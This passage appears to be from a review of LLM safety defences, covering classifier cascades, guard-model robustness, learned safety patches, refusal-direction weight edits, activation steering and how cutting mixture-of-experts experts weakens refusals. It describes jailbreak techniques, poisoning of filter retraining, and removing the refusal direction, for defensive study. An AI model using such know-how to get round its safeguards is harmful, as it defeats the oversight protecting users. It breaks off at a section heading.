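In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute needed for classification. They first replaced the separate classifiers for requests and replies with an exchange classifier, which reads both together. This makes coded language easier to catch, because a reply that looks harmless alone may look harmful beside the request, but it used 50% more compute than the previous system. They then put a smaller classifier in front, so that only suspicious exchanges reached the larger one.

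The last change replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of activations the main model has already produced. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and blocking depended on a weighted combination of the two scores.

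The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions about weapons, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
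| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is very large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% overhead when applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. The system refused 0.05% of requests in a trial alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so the over-refusal rate could be lower.

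Anthropic describes the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, which was the increase in refusals measured in the earlier study. In the newer paper's own comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073% of requests, so the final design cut refusals by about a third. Two of the intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one.

The evidence that the final system is the most robust is also weak. One serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand (the upper end of a 95% interval), which is higher than the measured rate for any of the other three designs. In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a technique that worked on all eight questions, which is more reassuring. But experts outside the bounty programme did find such techniques for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated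 tools, so this result needs some caution too.

These low refusal rates apply to filters for a narrow group of weapons, and most users never ask about anything similar. A biology company could see far more refusals. Filters for harassment or fraud, where context matters more, would probably refuse a larger share of ordinary traffic.

Other checks use more computing. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing in some launches. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI also screens content with small, fast classifiers before a reasoning model examines it. The reasoning model works from a written policy, so the operator can update the model's behavior by editing that policy. However, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can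 still outperform a model reasoning from the policy.

Most deployers can't directly copy the design that uses the least compute, a probe that reads the main model's activations. A company that rents a model doesn't have access to those activations, and the probe has to be retrained for each new model. A separate guard model avoids both problems but adds more compute to each request.

### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

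A filter that does well on familiar attacks may still miss new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Many of the new prompts hid the harmful purpose behind a business or research setting.

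The guard may have seen the published prompts, or very similar ones, during training. It may also rely on openly harmful words, which the new prompts mostly avoided. Young's data can't distinguish between these explanations, and it is debatable whether some of the new prompts should be blocked. In one, a supposed vendor asks how to access a company's vendor database, which a guard could reasonably allow without more context.

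The drops are also hard to compare across models. About 38% of the published prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that blocks very little would score much worse on the new set even if it detected harmful prompts equally well in both. This accounts for most or all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop, but it doesn't explain the result for Qwen3Guard, which by the published totals caught about 90% of the harmful prompts in the published set and at most 36% in the new one.

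Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, but it was already poor on the published prompts, with 56.2% accuracy, and fell to 49.7% on the new ones. Because there were only 145 new prompts, each guard's accuracy on them has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. That is too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop, but large enough that many of the differences between guards could be due to chance.

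These results suggest that deployers should expect a new guard to miss unfamiliar attacks, even if it scores well on benchmarks. Retraining the guard on observed failures can fix some of these gaps.

### Passing on a warning instead of blocking

A filter that can only block or allow a request must do one or the other even when its classification is uncertain. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents two versions of a method that instead puts a short safety report in front of the request and leaves the decision to the main model.

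The quick version uses Qwen3Guard-4B to label each request safe, controversial or unsafe. The software blocks unsafe requests and adds a report of about 28 tokens to the others, giving the label and any risk categories. The slower version uses an agent that can search for suspicious phrases, analyse the people and things mentioned, and run other classifiers before it writes its report. Those reports averaged about 186 tokens with GPT-OSS-20B as the agent and 303 with DeepSeek-V3.2. These lengths understate the total computation, especially for the agent, because they exclude the work of producing the reports.

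The table shows attack success in percent for Qwen3-Thinking on AdvBench.

| How the attack hides the request | No defence | Quick version | Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agent, GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that lend authority | 82 | 20 | 7 | 25 |
| A disguise that the model undoes | 98 | 67 | 1 | 15 |
| A story in one message | 75 | 46 | 7 | 26 |
| A story over several messages | 100 | 69 | 54 | 50 |
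| Text aimed at the model's safety reasoning | 88 | 70 | 54 | 27 |

The agents did much better than the quick version on most attacks, though about half of the attacks that told a story over several messages still succeeded. But these figures overstate the harm the defence prevented. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a fixed list of refusal phrases. A separate judge rated harmfulness from 1 (a refusal or safe answer) to 5. For attacks with citations, the undefended model's replies averaged 1.00, so almost none were harmful even though 82% counted as successes. For the other four attacks, ratings averaged between 2.0 and 3.2 without a defence and fell with all three defences, so the improvement there was probably real.

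It is unclear how much the reports themselves helped, because the results combine requests that the filter blocked with requests that it passed on. A filter that only blocked might have done nearly as well. The tests also used only harmful requests, so they did not measure whether warnings protect users from unnecessary refusals, which is their main potential advantage. Testing that would require harmless requests that sound dangerous.

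A report that wrongly labels a harmful request as safe could make the main model less careful than it would be with no report. In one case, a request for help with identity theft was presented as part of an educational project. The quick version labelled it safe, and the main model praised the project and offered suggestions. The DeepSeek agent marked the same request as suspicious, and the main model then answered cautiously. Xu and colleagues don't show how the main model would have responded without any report.

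### What rapid updates depend on

Rapid Response can't prevent the first successful attack. This may be acceptable if each success does little harm or if an attacker needs long-term access. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on it alone where a single answer could cause serious damage. Anthropic argues that building a weapon would require dozens of questions over weeks or months, which gives the company time to react. It forecast that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Even if that forecast is right, reacting quickly would offer little protection if an attacker could get everything needed in one afternoon.

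The operator also has to notice the failure. Anthropic reviews conversations with slower, more accurate classifiers, pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a jailbreak that works across many questions, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. A small company may do none of this, and nobody can monitor a model that strangers run on their own computers. Attackers who keep a working method private are harder to detect than those who publish it.

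Finally, the filter learns from text that attackers wrote. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, showed that attackers can plant instructions in jailbreaks to corrupt the generated variants, so that the retrained filter blocks harmless requests or misses later attacks. Operators should inspect the variants and compare the old and new filters on separate sets of harmless and harmful requests before deployment. A general test could still miss a planted weakness that appears only with particular wording, so a quick way to restore the previous filter is also useful.

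## Small edits to a model's parameters and activations

Retraining a filter does not change the main model, so it gives no protection when someone runs the model without the filter. Other fixes change how the model itself processes a request. The smallest of these add a short learned input or adjust some of the model's parameters or activations, and several need only about 50 pairs of example prompts.

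### A learned prefix as a safety patch

A model first converts each token in a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. A written system prompt can use only the embeddings of real tokens. A learned prefix sits in the same place, but training sets its numbers directly, so they need not match those of any real tokens.

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, call such a prefix a safety patch, after the small updates that software companies release between major versions. Their patch takes up the space of 50 tokens and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Each token embedding in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 parameters, equivalent to about 0.003% of the model's 6.7 billion.

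Training requires a safer reference model to imitate. The developer needs only its replies, so it can be another company's model. In the first stage, the algorithm adjusts the prefix until the patched model gives a high probability to the reference model's replies. The second stage uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, a preferred one from the reference model and a rejected one from the unpatched model, and minimises this loss:

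loss = −log σ(β · [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

Δ is how much the prefix raises the log-probability of a reply, σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as Δ for the preferred reply increases relative to Δ for the rejected one.

With only the first stage, the model wrote fluently but stayed almost as toxic as before. With only the second, it became less toxic but much less fluent. When training began from the embeddings of a written safety instruction, 82% of test prompts produced no toxic reply, compared with 34% when it began from random numbers.

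Training the toxicity patch for Llama-2-7B took 1,079 prompts and 1.7 GPU-hours, while training its reference model took about 96 GPU-hours. The patch therefore reduces compute only if a suitable reference model already exists. The patch file is 4.7 MB, compared with 13 GB for the whole model, and this smaller size would help a company that has to update phones or remote sites.

The patch increased running time by 2.5%. Arif and colleagues compare this with a 24% increase for LoRA, a common method that adds small trained matrices throughout the model. LoRA reduced toxicity slightly more than the patch did. The running-time comparison is unfair to LoRA, because engineers can usually merge its matrices into the weights before deployment, which removes the extra running time.

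### Toxicity, gendered language and harmful requests

The toxicity test used 120 held-out openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations. Each model continued every opening 25 times, and an opening counted as a failure if any continuation was toxic. The table gives the failure rate in percent, then the patch's effect on perplexity (lower means more predictable text) and on accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

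| Model | No fix | Written instruction | Patch | Reference model | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2 | 83.1 | 12.5 | 46.7 | 8.7 → 10.9 | 45.7 → 45.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3 | 89.1 | 45.8 | 35.8 | 8.0 → 14.4 | 66.0 → 65.9 |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7 | 90.3 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 9.1 → 12.6 | 49.4 → 44.0 |

The patch worked far better than the written instruction ("Generate safe responses."). However, the two Llama models were base versions with no training in following instructions, so the instruction was a weak baseline. On two of the three models, the patch also outperformed the reference model it imitated, probably because training used only the least toxic of the reference model's 25 replies to each prompt. The patches also worked on ATTAQ, a different set of prompts, where failure rates fell from 75–84% to 0–18%.

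As side effects, perplexity rose for all three models, and accuracy on MMLU fell by more than five points for Aya but barely changed for the Llama models. The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a later experiment on Llama-2-7B, again with 120 prompts and 25 continuations per prompt, the failure rate was 43% after a toxicity patch, over three times the figure in the table.

For gender bias, Arif and colleagues measured the share of generated sentences that contained a gendered word such as "he" or "she". The patch cut this from about 30% to 1% or less on three models. It had less effect on a second measure, the gap between the probabilities that the next word is female or male. In Vicuna-13B, that gap fell only from 0.45 to 0.43, while the reference model reached 0.14.

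The published examples suggest that the patch may have taught the model a stock answer. Given an opening about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting, the patched Vicuna-7B continued both with the same description of a social, outgoing person who enjoys travelling. Perplexity can't reveal this problem because a stock answer is still fluent.

Attack success on 320 HarmBench requests fell from 68–70% to zero in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, matching the reference models. Three jailbreak methods that had always succeeded also dropped to zero, including one that revised its prompts after each failure, though it had only five attempts. The researchers made the vulnerable models by fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and the reference models by fine-tuning on refusals, so this comparison included no commercial releases.

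But Arif and colleagues trained this patch only on refusals and did not test it on harmless requests, so a patch that made the model refuse everything would have scored just as well. This is a serious possibility because the perplexity of the patched model's replies matches the reference model's to four decimal places on all three models (9.0158 for both versions of Gemma, for example). Separately generated replies would almost never match so closely unless both models gave the same refusal every time. The match could also be a mistake in the table.

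### Why patches do not combine well

The paper's experiments on Llama-2-7B contradict the claim in its conclusion that safety patches combine as simply as successive software updates. Averaging a toxicity patch and a bias patch left toxic continuations for 100% of the openings. Training a bias patch to work alongside the toxicity patch left them for 83%. The best method was to continue training the toxicity patch on bias while mixing in toxicity examples. Toxicity failures then rose from 43% to 58%, and gendered sentences fell to 3%.

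Adding refusal of harmful requests as a third goal raised toxicity failures to 85%, although the single patch then gave safe replies to 94% of harmful requests. Training one patch on all the problems together would probably work better, but Arif and colleagues tested only patches built in sequence or merged afterwards.

The patch also sits at the start of the input. With SafeEnd, a safety example worked well at the end of a long prompt but did little at the start. Nobody has tested whether a learned prefix keeps its effect after tens of thousands of tokens of conversation. Only someone who controls the software running the model can insert embeddings, and anyone else running a copy can leave them out.

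### The refusal direction

At each token, a model keeps a list of several thousand activations, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. The points for harmful and harmless requests tend to lie in different regions, and the line from one region to the other gives a direction.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction of this kind controls much of the refusal behaviour in many open chat models. When they removed it from the activations, the models answered harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused even harmless ones. This is the refusal direction. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, use it to strengthen refusals with a method called Rank-One Safety Injection, or ROSI, which has four steps:

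1. Run the model on 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions and record the activations, typically at the last token.
2. Average each set and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, which gives s = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).
3. Repeat this for different layers, keep the direction that works best on separate validation prompts, and scale it to length 1 (written ŝ).
4. Change every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream.

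The change in the last step is

W′ = W + α · ŝ · w̄ᵀ

where α sets the strength and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. Every column of the added matrix is a multiple of ŝ, which is what "rank-one" means. If x is the input to the matrix, the new output is

W′x = Wx + α · (w̄·x) · ŝ

so the edit pushes the activations along the refusal direction. The size of the push depends on w̄·x, which equals the average of the numbers in the original output. That average can be positive for one input and negative for another, so the formula doesn't guarantee a push towards refusal every time. The case for ROSI therefore rests on its test results.

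### What the weight edit achieved

Abu Shairah and colleagues applied ROSI to nine models with ordinary safety training. The table gives percentages for five of them before and after the edit. The first column covers 550 plainly harmful requests, the second covers 512 ordinary instructions, and the third covers WildJailbreak, a large set of jailbreaks.

| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests | Ordinary requests answered | Jailbreak success |
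|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 89.4 → 44.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 91.8 → 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.9 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.4 | 81.2 → 43.9 |

These are large gains for an edit that needs no training, and most scores on general benchmarks changed by less than a point. But on four of the five models, more than a third of the jailbreaks still succeeded.

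Pushing every request towards refusal might lower the response criterion, c, without improving discriminability, d'. Llama-3.2-1B fits this pattern if every safe reply counts as a refusal, as its d' stayed at about 3.2 while c fell from 0.8 to 0.1. In Yi-6B, d' rose from about 3.5 to 4.6, but the starting value depends on only two unanswered requests out of 512. The ordinary instructions were also easy to recognise as harmless. Questions that only sound dangerous, like those in XSTest, would have been a harder test.

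ROSI also restored some refusals in Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to answer everything. The refusal direction in these models was too weak to copy, so Abu Shairah and colleagues added a safety system prompt while recording the activations and removed it afterwards. Safe replies rose from 50.0% to 86.0% in a 3-billion-parameter model and from 65.8% to 100% in an 8-billion-parameter model. When they recorded the activations without the safety prompt, the edit made three of the four Dolphin models less safe.

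The 8-billion-parameter model's perfect score on plain harmful requests is misleading on its own, because a well-known family of role-play jailbreaks still succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%. Tests with plain requests therefore reveal little about how well an edited model resists disguised ones.

### Adjusting activations during each response

The same kind of direction can also work without a permanent edit. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, leave the weights alone and shift the activations each time the model processes a prompt. At selected layers, their software changes the activations h at the last token of the prompt to

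h′ = h + α · (d ⊙ m)

Here d is the safety direction, m is a mask of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The mask keeps only the largest entries of d. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, changing about 5% of the numbers worked nearly as well as changing all of them.

Shen and colleagues find d by applying principal component analysis to harmful and harmless prompts together. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, so d is a useful safety direction only if harmfulness is the main difference between the two sets. If the harmful prompts were also much longer, for instance, d might partly reflect length. Subtracting averages, as ROSI does, carries a similar risk, so the two sets need to match in everything except harm.

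In the researchers' plots of activations from the deeper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, disguised harmful requests lay between plain harmful requests and harmless ones. Adding the safety direction should move the disguised requests back towards the region where the model refuses, so it might stop jailbreaks.

The main practical difference from ROSI is that an operator of Jailbreak Antidote can change α for each request. The operator could, for example, use a higher value for anonymous users than for a verified hospital, and can set it to zero if problems appear. A weight edit has the same strength for every user, but it is part of every copy of the model and needs no special software. Neither method is tamper-proof, since anyone with the weights can subtract the refusal direction as easily as add it.

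### Strengthening the parts that produce refusals

Instead of adding a direction, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, amplify parts of the model that already contribute to refusals. They started with 51 pairs of prompts that differed in a harmful word, such as a request to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items. They then looked for three kinds of component:

- detection heads, which pay more attention to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement;
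- refusal heads, which add to the refusal direction while the model writes its reply;
- safety neurons, which also add to that direction but process one token at a time.

Heads are the parts of a layer that let a model draw on earlier tokens. The edit doubles the output weights of the top 3% of detection and refusal heads. In some models, it also multiplies the output weights of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5.

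There is good evidence that these components matter. Switching off 1% of them cut safe replies under attack from 75% to 2% in Llama-3-8B. When Chu and colleagues swapped the detection heads' output between a harmful prompt and a matching harmless one, the activity of the refusal heads changed accordingly in five of six models. Llama-3-8B was the exception, so its refusals may also depend on other routes.

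The researchers also compared their edit with two other defences on 100 prompts from GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The figures are percentages of safe replies.

| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 45 | 59 | 62 |
| Weight scaling | 98 | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| SmoothLLM | 100 | 92 | 99 | 97 |
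| Activation steering | 82 | 70 | 96 | 83 |

Weight scaling and SmoothLLM effectively tied, differing by two replies out of 300. SmoothLLM, which answers several altered copies of each prompt, had an advantage in this test because its alterations break up the kind of string that GCG adds. In earlier comparisons, SmoothLLM did much worse against other jailbreaks. The steering result comes from adding the refusal direction during each response and does not show how well Jailbreak Antidote would have done.

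The weight edit needs much less computation than SmoothLLM, which processed six copies of every prompt. It adds no computation when the model runs because it changes the values of existing weights without adding new ones. ROSI also adds none, since its added matrix has the same shape as the original and merges into it. Steering needs an extra addition at each layer it changes, which takes very little time but requires modified software.

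### How the edit held up under new attacks

The 98% average does not account for an attacker who adapts to the edit. Chu and colleagues also rebuilt the GCG strings against each edited model and tested PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps revising the attack prompt. They measured over-refusal on 1,000 harmless requests that sound suspicious. All figures are percentages measured before and after the edit.

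| Model | Safe replies, rebuilt GCG | Safe replies, PAIR | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77 → 98 | 94 → 96 | 38.8 → 45.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 53 → 87 | 86 → 94 | 69.4 → 64.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 → 62 | 2 → 34 | 31.6 → 48.3 |
| Guanaco-7B | 10 → 18 | 0 → 6 | 19.7 → 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30 → 70 | 4 → 20 | 18.8 → 28.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53 → 89 | 48 → 94 | 26.1 → 35.9 |

For the three models in the comparison with SmoothLLM, average safety under the rebuilt attack was 83%, well below 98%. Mistral's safety fell the most, from 95% to 62%. The edit still helped every model, but PAIR attacks still succeeded against Mistral, Guanaco and Qwen2.5 most of the time.

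Refusals of harmless requests rose in five of the six models. Chu and colleagues call the changes marginal, but that is hard to accept for Mistral, where these refusals rose by half. They counted refusals by searching for set phrases, so the rates are approximate. Performance on ordinary tasks also fell slightly. The paper reports an average loss of 1.7% on four benchmarks, but the figures in its table average about 2 points. Qwen2.5 lost almost 8 points on a test of physical reasoning.

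The edit's strength needs careful tuning. Multiplying the top 3% of heads in Llama-2-7B by four instead of two left only 6% of replies safe under GCG, far fewer than with no edit. Adding safety neurons helped most models but cut Llama-3-8B's safe replies under another attack from 89% to 27%. The best settings therefore differ between models. Chu and colleagues chose them partly using results on the same attacks they report, so the edits will probably work somewhat less well against a new attack.

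### Edits that act only when there are signs of risk

All of these edits affect harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so they can cause over-refusal. Gating is meant to avoid this by applying the intervention only when something indicates risk. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe one such method in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*. The "neuron" in the title is a small counter that they add to the software, not one of the model's own neurons, and the method corrects the model's choice of words instead of its activations.

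A small safety-trained model runs beside the main one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family. At each token, the software compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token:

I = ½ · Σ |p(main) − p(safe)|

I is 0 when they agree completely and 1 when they have nothing in common. The counter v adds up recent disagreement and gradually forgets older values:

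v ← (1 − 1/τ) · v + I

When v reaches a threshold, the software moves the main model's probabilities towards the safe model's, picks the next token and resets the counter. With τ = 2 and a threshold of 1, chosen here for illustration, a steady disagreement of 0.6 would raise v to 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.05, triggering the correction on the third token. A single disagreement of 0.8 followed by values of 0.1 would never trigger it.

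Before answering, the main model also rates the request from 0 to 10 for severity and three other signs of risk. If the combined score is above 5, each correction moves the main model's probabilities 90% of the way to the safe model's. Otherwise, it moves them 10% of the way. Suppose the main model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.70 and the safe model gives it 0.05. The strong correction lowers the main model's probability to about 0.12, and the weak one lowers it to about 0.64.

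This design should cause less over-refusal than a constant correction of the same strength, but the counter alone can't ensure that, because a 1-billion-parameter model will often disagree with a larger one for reasons unrelated to safety, such as being worse at mathematics. The weak setting is the main protection for harmless users, and it depends on the main model judging their requests correctly.

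Because the correction depends on the main model's risk estimate, a jailbreak that makes the main model rate a harmful request as low-risk reduces the correction to 10%, which may have no effect. Bayoumi and colleagues removed the classifier that controlled their layered defence for much the same reason. Gating can therefore reduce over-refusal but let more attacks through. To measure this trade-off, a tester would need to run the same correction with and without the gate, on both jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

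Gating doesn't reduce computation here either, because the small model has to process every token whether or not the correction is applied. Running a 1-billion-parameter model alongside an 8-billion-parameter one adds very roughly an eighth to the computation, on top of the initial rating, which is far more than a weight edit or a simple shift in activations adds. However, one small safety model can serve several larger models in the same family, so a developer needs to train it only once.

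### From small open models to frontier ones

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Chu and colleagues tested no models above 8 billion parameters, Arif and colleagues tested none above 13 billion, and the largest model used to test ROSI had 24 billion. Jailbreak Antidote covers the widest range, from 2 to 72 billion. All of these models are much weaker than the best current ones.

Larger models may tolerate such edits better. When ROSI was applied to the Qwen2.5 family, the share of ordinary requests that the model answered fell by 7.2 points in the smallest model but only 0.6 in the largest. Anthropic's probe worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, so frontier models also contain useful safety signals. But the probe only reads activations, and activations that are useful for detection aren't necessarily good ones to edit.

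Stronger models may also have less to gain. Llama-2-7B gave safe replies to 99.8% of plain harmful requests before ROSI, and Shen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B was already close to the best possible score under several attacks. The effect of these edits on long reasoning is also uncertain, because the published tests mostly use short answers. An edit that is harmless over a 200-token reply might have effects that build up over a 20,000-token trace.

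Only the developer of a closed frontier model can make these edits to it, and that developer usually has the resources for more thorough safety training. The methods are more useful to an organisation that runs its own open-weight model and finds a specific weakness. A weight edit is the most attractive option there because it needs little data and adds no computation when the model runs. The organisation should tune the edit's strength on one set of attacks, test it on another, and keep the original weights in case the edited model starts to fail on harmless requests.

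## A loss of safety caused by cheaper serving, and its repair

Changes that make a model faster or cheaper to run can also weaken its safety by accident. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studied one such change in mixture-of-experts models, the design behind most recent open-weight language models. Using fewer experts than usual made some models answer many more harmful requests, although their accuracy hardly fell. The repair is to use the usual number of experts at the start of each response and the smaller number afterwards.

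### Why operators use fewer experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, in place of one large one. For each token, a component called the router scores the experts and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per token, so only about 3.4 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters are active at once. The layer then combines the chosen experts' outputs:

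output = w₁·f₁(x) + w₂·f₂(x) + … + wₖ·fₖ(x)

Here x is the token's activations, fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and wᵢ is a mixing weight based on the router's score. Some models add shared experts that process every token.

An operator can lower the number of experts per token, k, without retraining the model. In vLLM, a widely used program for running models, this takes one line of configuration. vllm-mlx is a similar program for Apple computers, and its guide *MoE top_k override (--moe-top-k)* presents the change as a small loss of quality in return for more speed.

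Good evidence supports that view if quality means accuracy. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts*, found that nine models kept 98.8% of their performance on average with about two thirds of their usual experts. Four of them, timed at similar settings, mostly ran 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. But the eleven main benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics, code and reasoning, and none tested safety.

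### Qwen3-30B-A3B with fewer experts

Potraghloo and colleagues tested nine models on 472 harmful requests from HarmBench and a similar benchmark, StrongREJECT. They sent each request on its own and inside two jailbreak templates. Refusal suppression forbids apologies and disclaimers, and prefix injection dictates the opening words of the answer. The table shows attack success for Qwen3-30B-A3B, as judged by Llama Guard 3, and its accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems.

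| Experts per token | Plain requests | Refusal suppression | Prefix injection | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (original) | 1.27% | 9.96% | 5.51% | 92.7% |
| 6 | 1.27% | 5.72% | 1.91% | 92.0% |
| 4 | 2.54% | 3.18% | 2.12% | 84.5% |
| 2 | 31.57% | 34.75% | 53.18% | 3.1% |

McNemar's test, used for these figures, compares the two versions of the model prompt by prompt and counts only the requests where one reply was safe and the other harmful. Each version always picked the most probable next token, which removes most of the randomness from the comparison. When the number of experts fell from eight to two, 147 plain requests went from a safe reply to a harmful one and 4 went the other way. If the cut had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 1.5 × 10⁻³⁸. With four experts the split was 8 to 2,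 which could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

The test shows that the judge's labels changed, but not that the replies were dangerous. In 67 of the 147 cases the reply was degenerate, meaning more than half of its three-word sequences were repeats. When a second judge, HarmBench's own classifier, labelled the replies, attack success rose by only 1.5 percentage points. With two experts the model could hardly do arithmetic, so the operator would have noticed a problem with any accuracy test. Its refusal rates on XSTest imply that d' fell from about 2.0 to 0.7. The model had become much worse at recognising harmful requests, but also much worse at helping with them.

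Moderate cuts made Qwen3-30B-A3B safer against both jailbreak templates, and the result held under the second judge. The reason is unknown, because Potraghloo and colleagues left this model out of their analysis of activations.

### Losses that accuracy tests missed

The results were more worrying in three other models, which still worked well after the cut. With about two thirds of the usual experts, attack success under refusal suppression rose by 18.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 9.5 in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than two points in each. The other six models showed no significant rise with this template at this setting.

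Calculations on graphics processors vary slightly between runs, so Potraghloo and colleagues also reran the original models with the prompts in a different order. Attack success changed by at most 2.75 points across the seven models in the main comparison, far less than the rises in Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE. Two people also rated the replies without knowing which version had written each one. They confirmed most of the rise in Qwen1.5-MoE, finding 13.6 points, but found only 2.5 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which was not statistically significant. Their figures differed from Llama Guard 3's partly because it counts many vague or partial answers as harmful.

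A safety test with plain requests would also have missed the problem in Qwen1.5-MoE. The cut turned 14 safe replies harmful and 14 harmful replies safe, so attack success stayed at 7.6%. Averages often hide changes like this. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study of compressed models in which 5% to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong while accuracy fell by less than 2%.

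On XSTest, an operator could have taken the effect of the cut for a welcome drop in over-refusal. Qwen1.5-MoE's refusals of harmless requests fell from 24.0% to 18.8%, while its refusals of unsafe ones fell only from 97.0% to 95.5%. The model distinguished the two kinds of request about as well as before (d' stayed at about 2.6), but it became less inclined to refuse either kind (c rose from about −0.6 to −0.4).

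Differences in how the models weight their experts partly explain why only some were affected. Some models rescale the chosen experts' mixing weights to a fixed total. In the others, dropping an expert also shrinks the experts' combined contribution to the layer. All five models without rescaling became significantly less safe under refusal suppression at one or more of the reduced settings. Of the four with rescaling, only Qwen3-30B-A3B did, and only with two experts.

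Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one would be a bad fix. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) reports that this raised the perplexity of OLMoE with four experts from 15.3 under its original rule to 27,852. Potraghloo and colleagues instead scaled the remaining weights back to their original total. Under refusal suppression, this removed the rise in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and almost all of it in OLMoE, but left 12.3 points of it in Qwen1.5-MoE.

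### Using all the experts at the start

SafeStart works on every request, without trying to detect harmful ones:

1. vLLM processes the whole prompt with all the usual experts, which also produces the first token of the reply.
2. It generates the second to eighth tokens with all the usual experts too.
3. From the ninth token on, added code keeps only the highest-scoring experts, gives the others a weight of zero and skips reading them from memory.

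Potraghloo and colleagues chose where to act by comparing replies before and after the cut in experts. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 replies that turned harmful under refusal suppression differed from the original at the first token. To test whether the opening caused the change, they used fewer experts only for the prompt and first token, then let the original model finish. This reproduced 91% of the rise in harmful replies in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% in OLMoE. When they instead used the original model for the prompt and first token and fewer experts for the rest, at most 0.9 points of the rise remained in any of the three affected models.

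The refusal direction, which ROSI uses to strengthen refusals, helps explain this. Cutting experts moved the activations at the last prompt token along that direction, towards the region for harmless requests. Undoing only this movement removed 97% of the rise caused by the first token in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE, while changes along random directions did not help.

Nearly all refusals moved toward compliance by a similar amount, so the cut mostly overturned those that were already uncertain. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 70% of the least confident third of refusals became harmful responses, compared with 13% of the most confident third. This fits the XSTest result, where the threshold for refusing changed but the ability to distinguish safe from unsafe requests did not.

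### How much safety and speed remained

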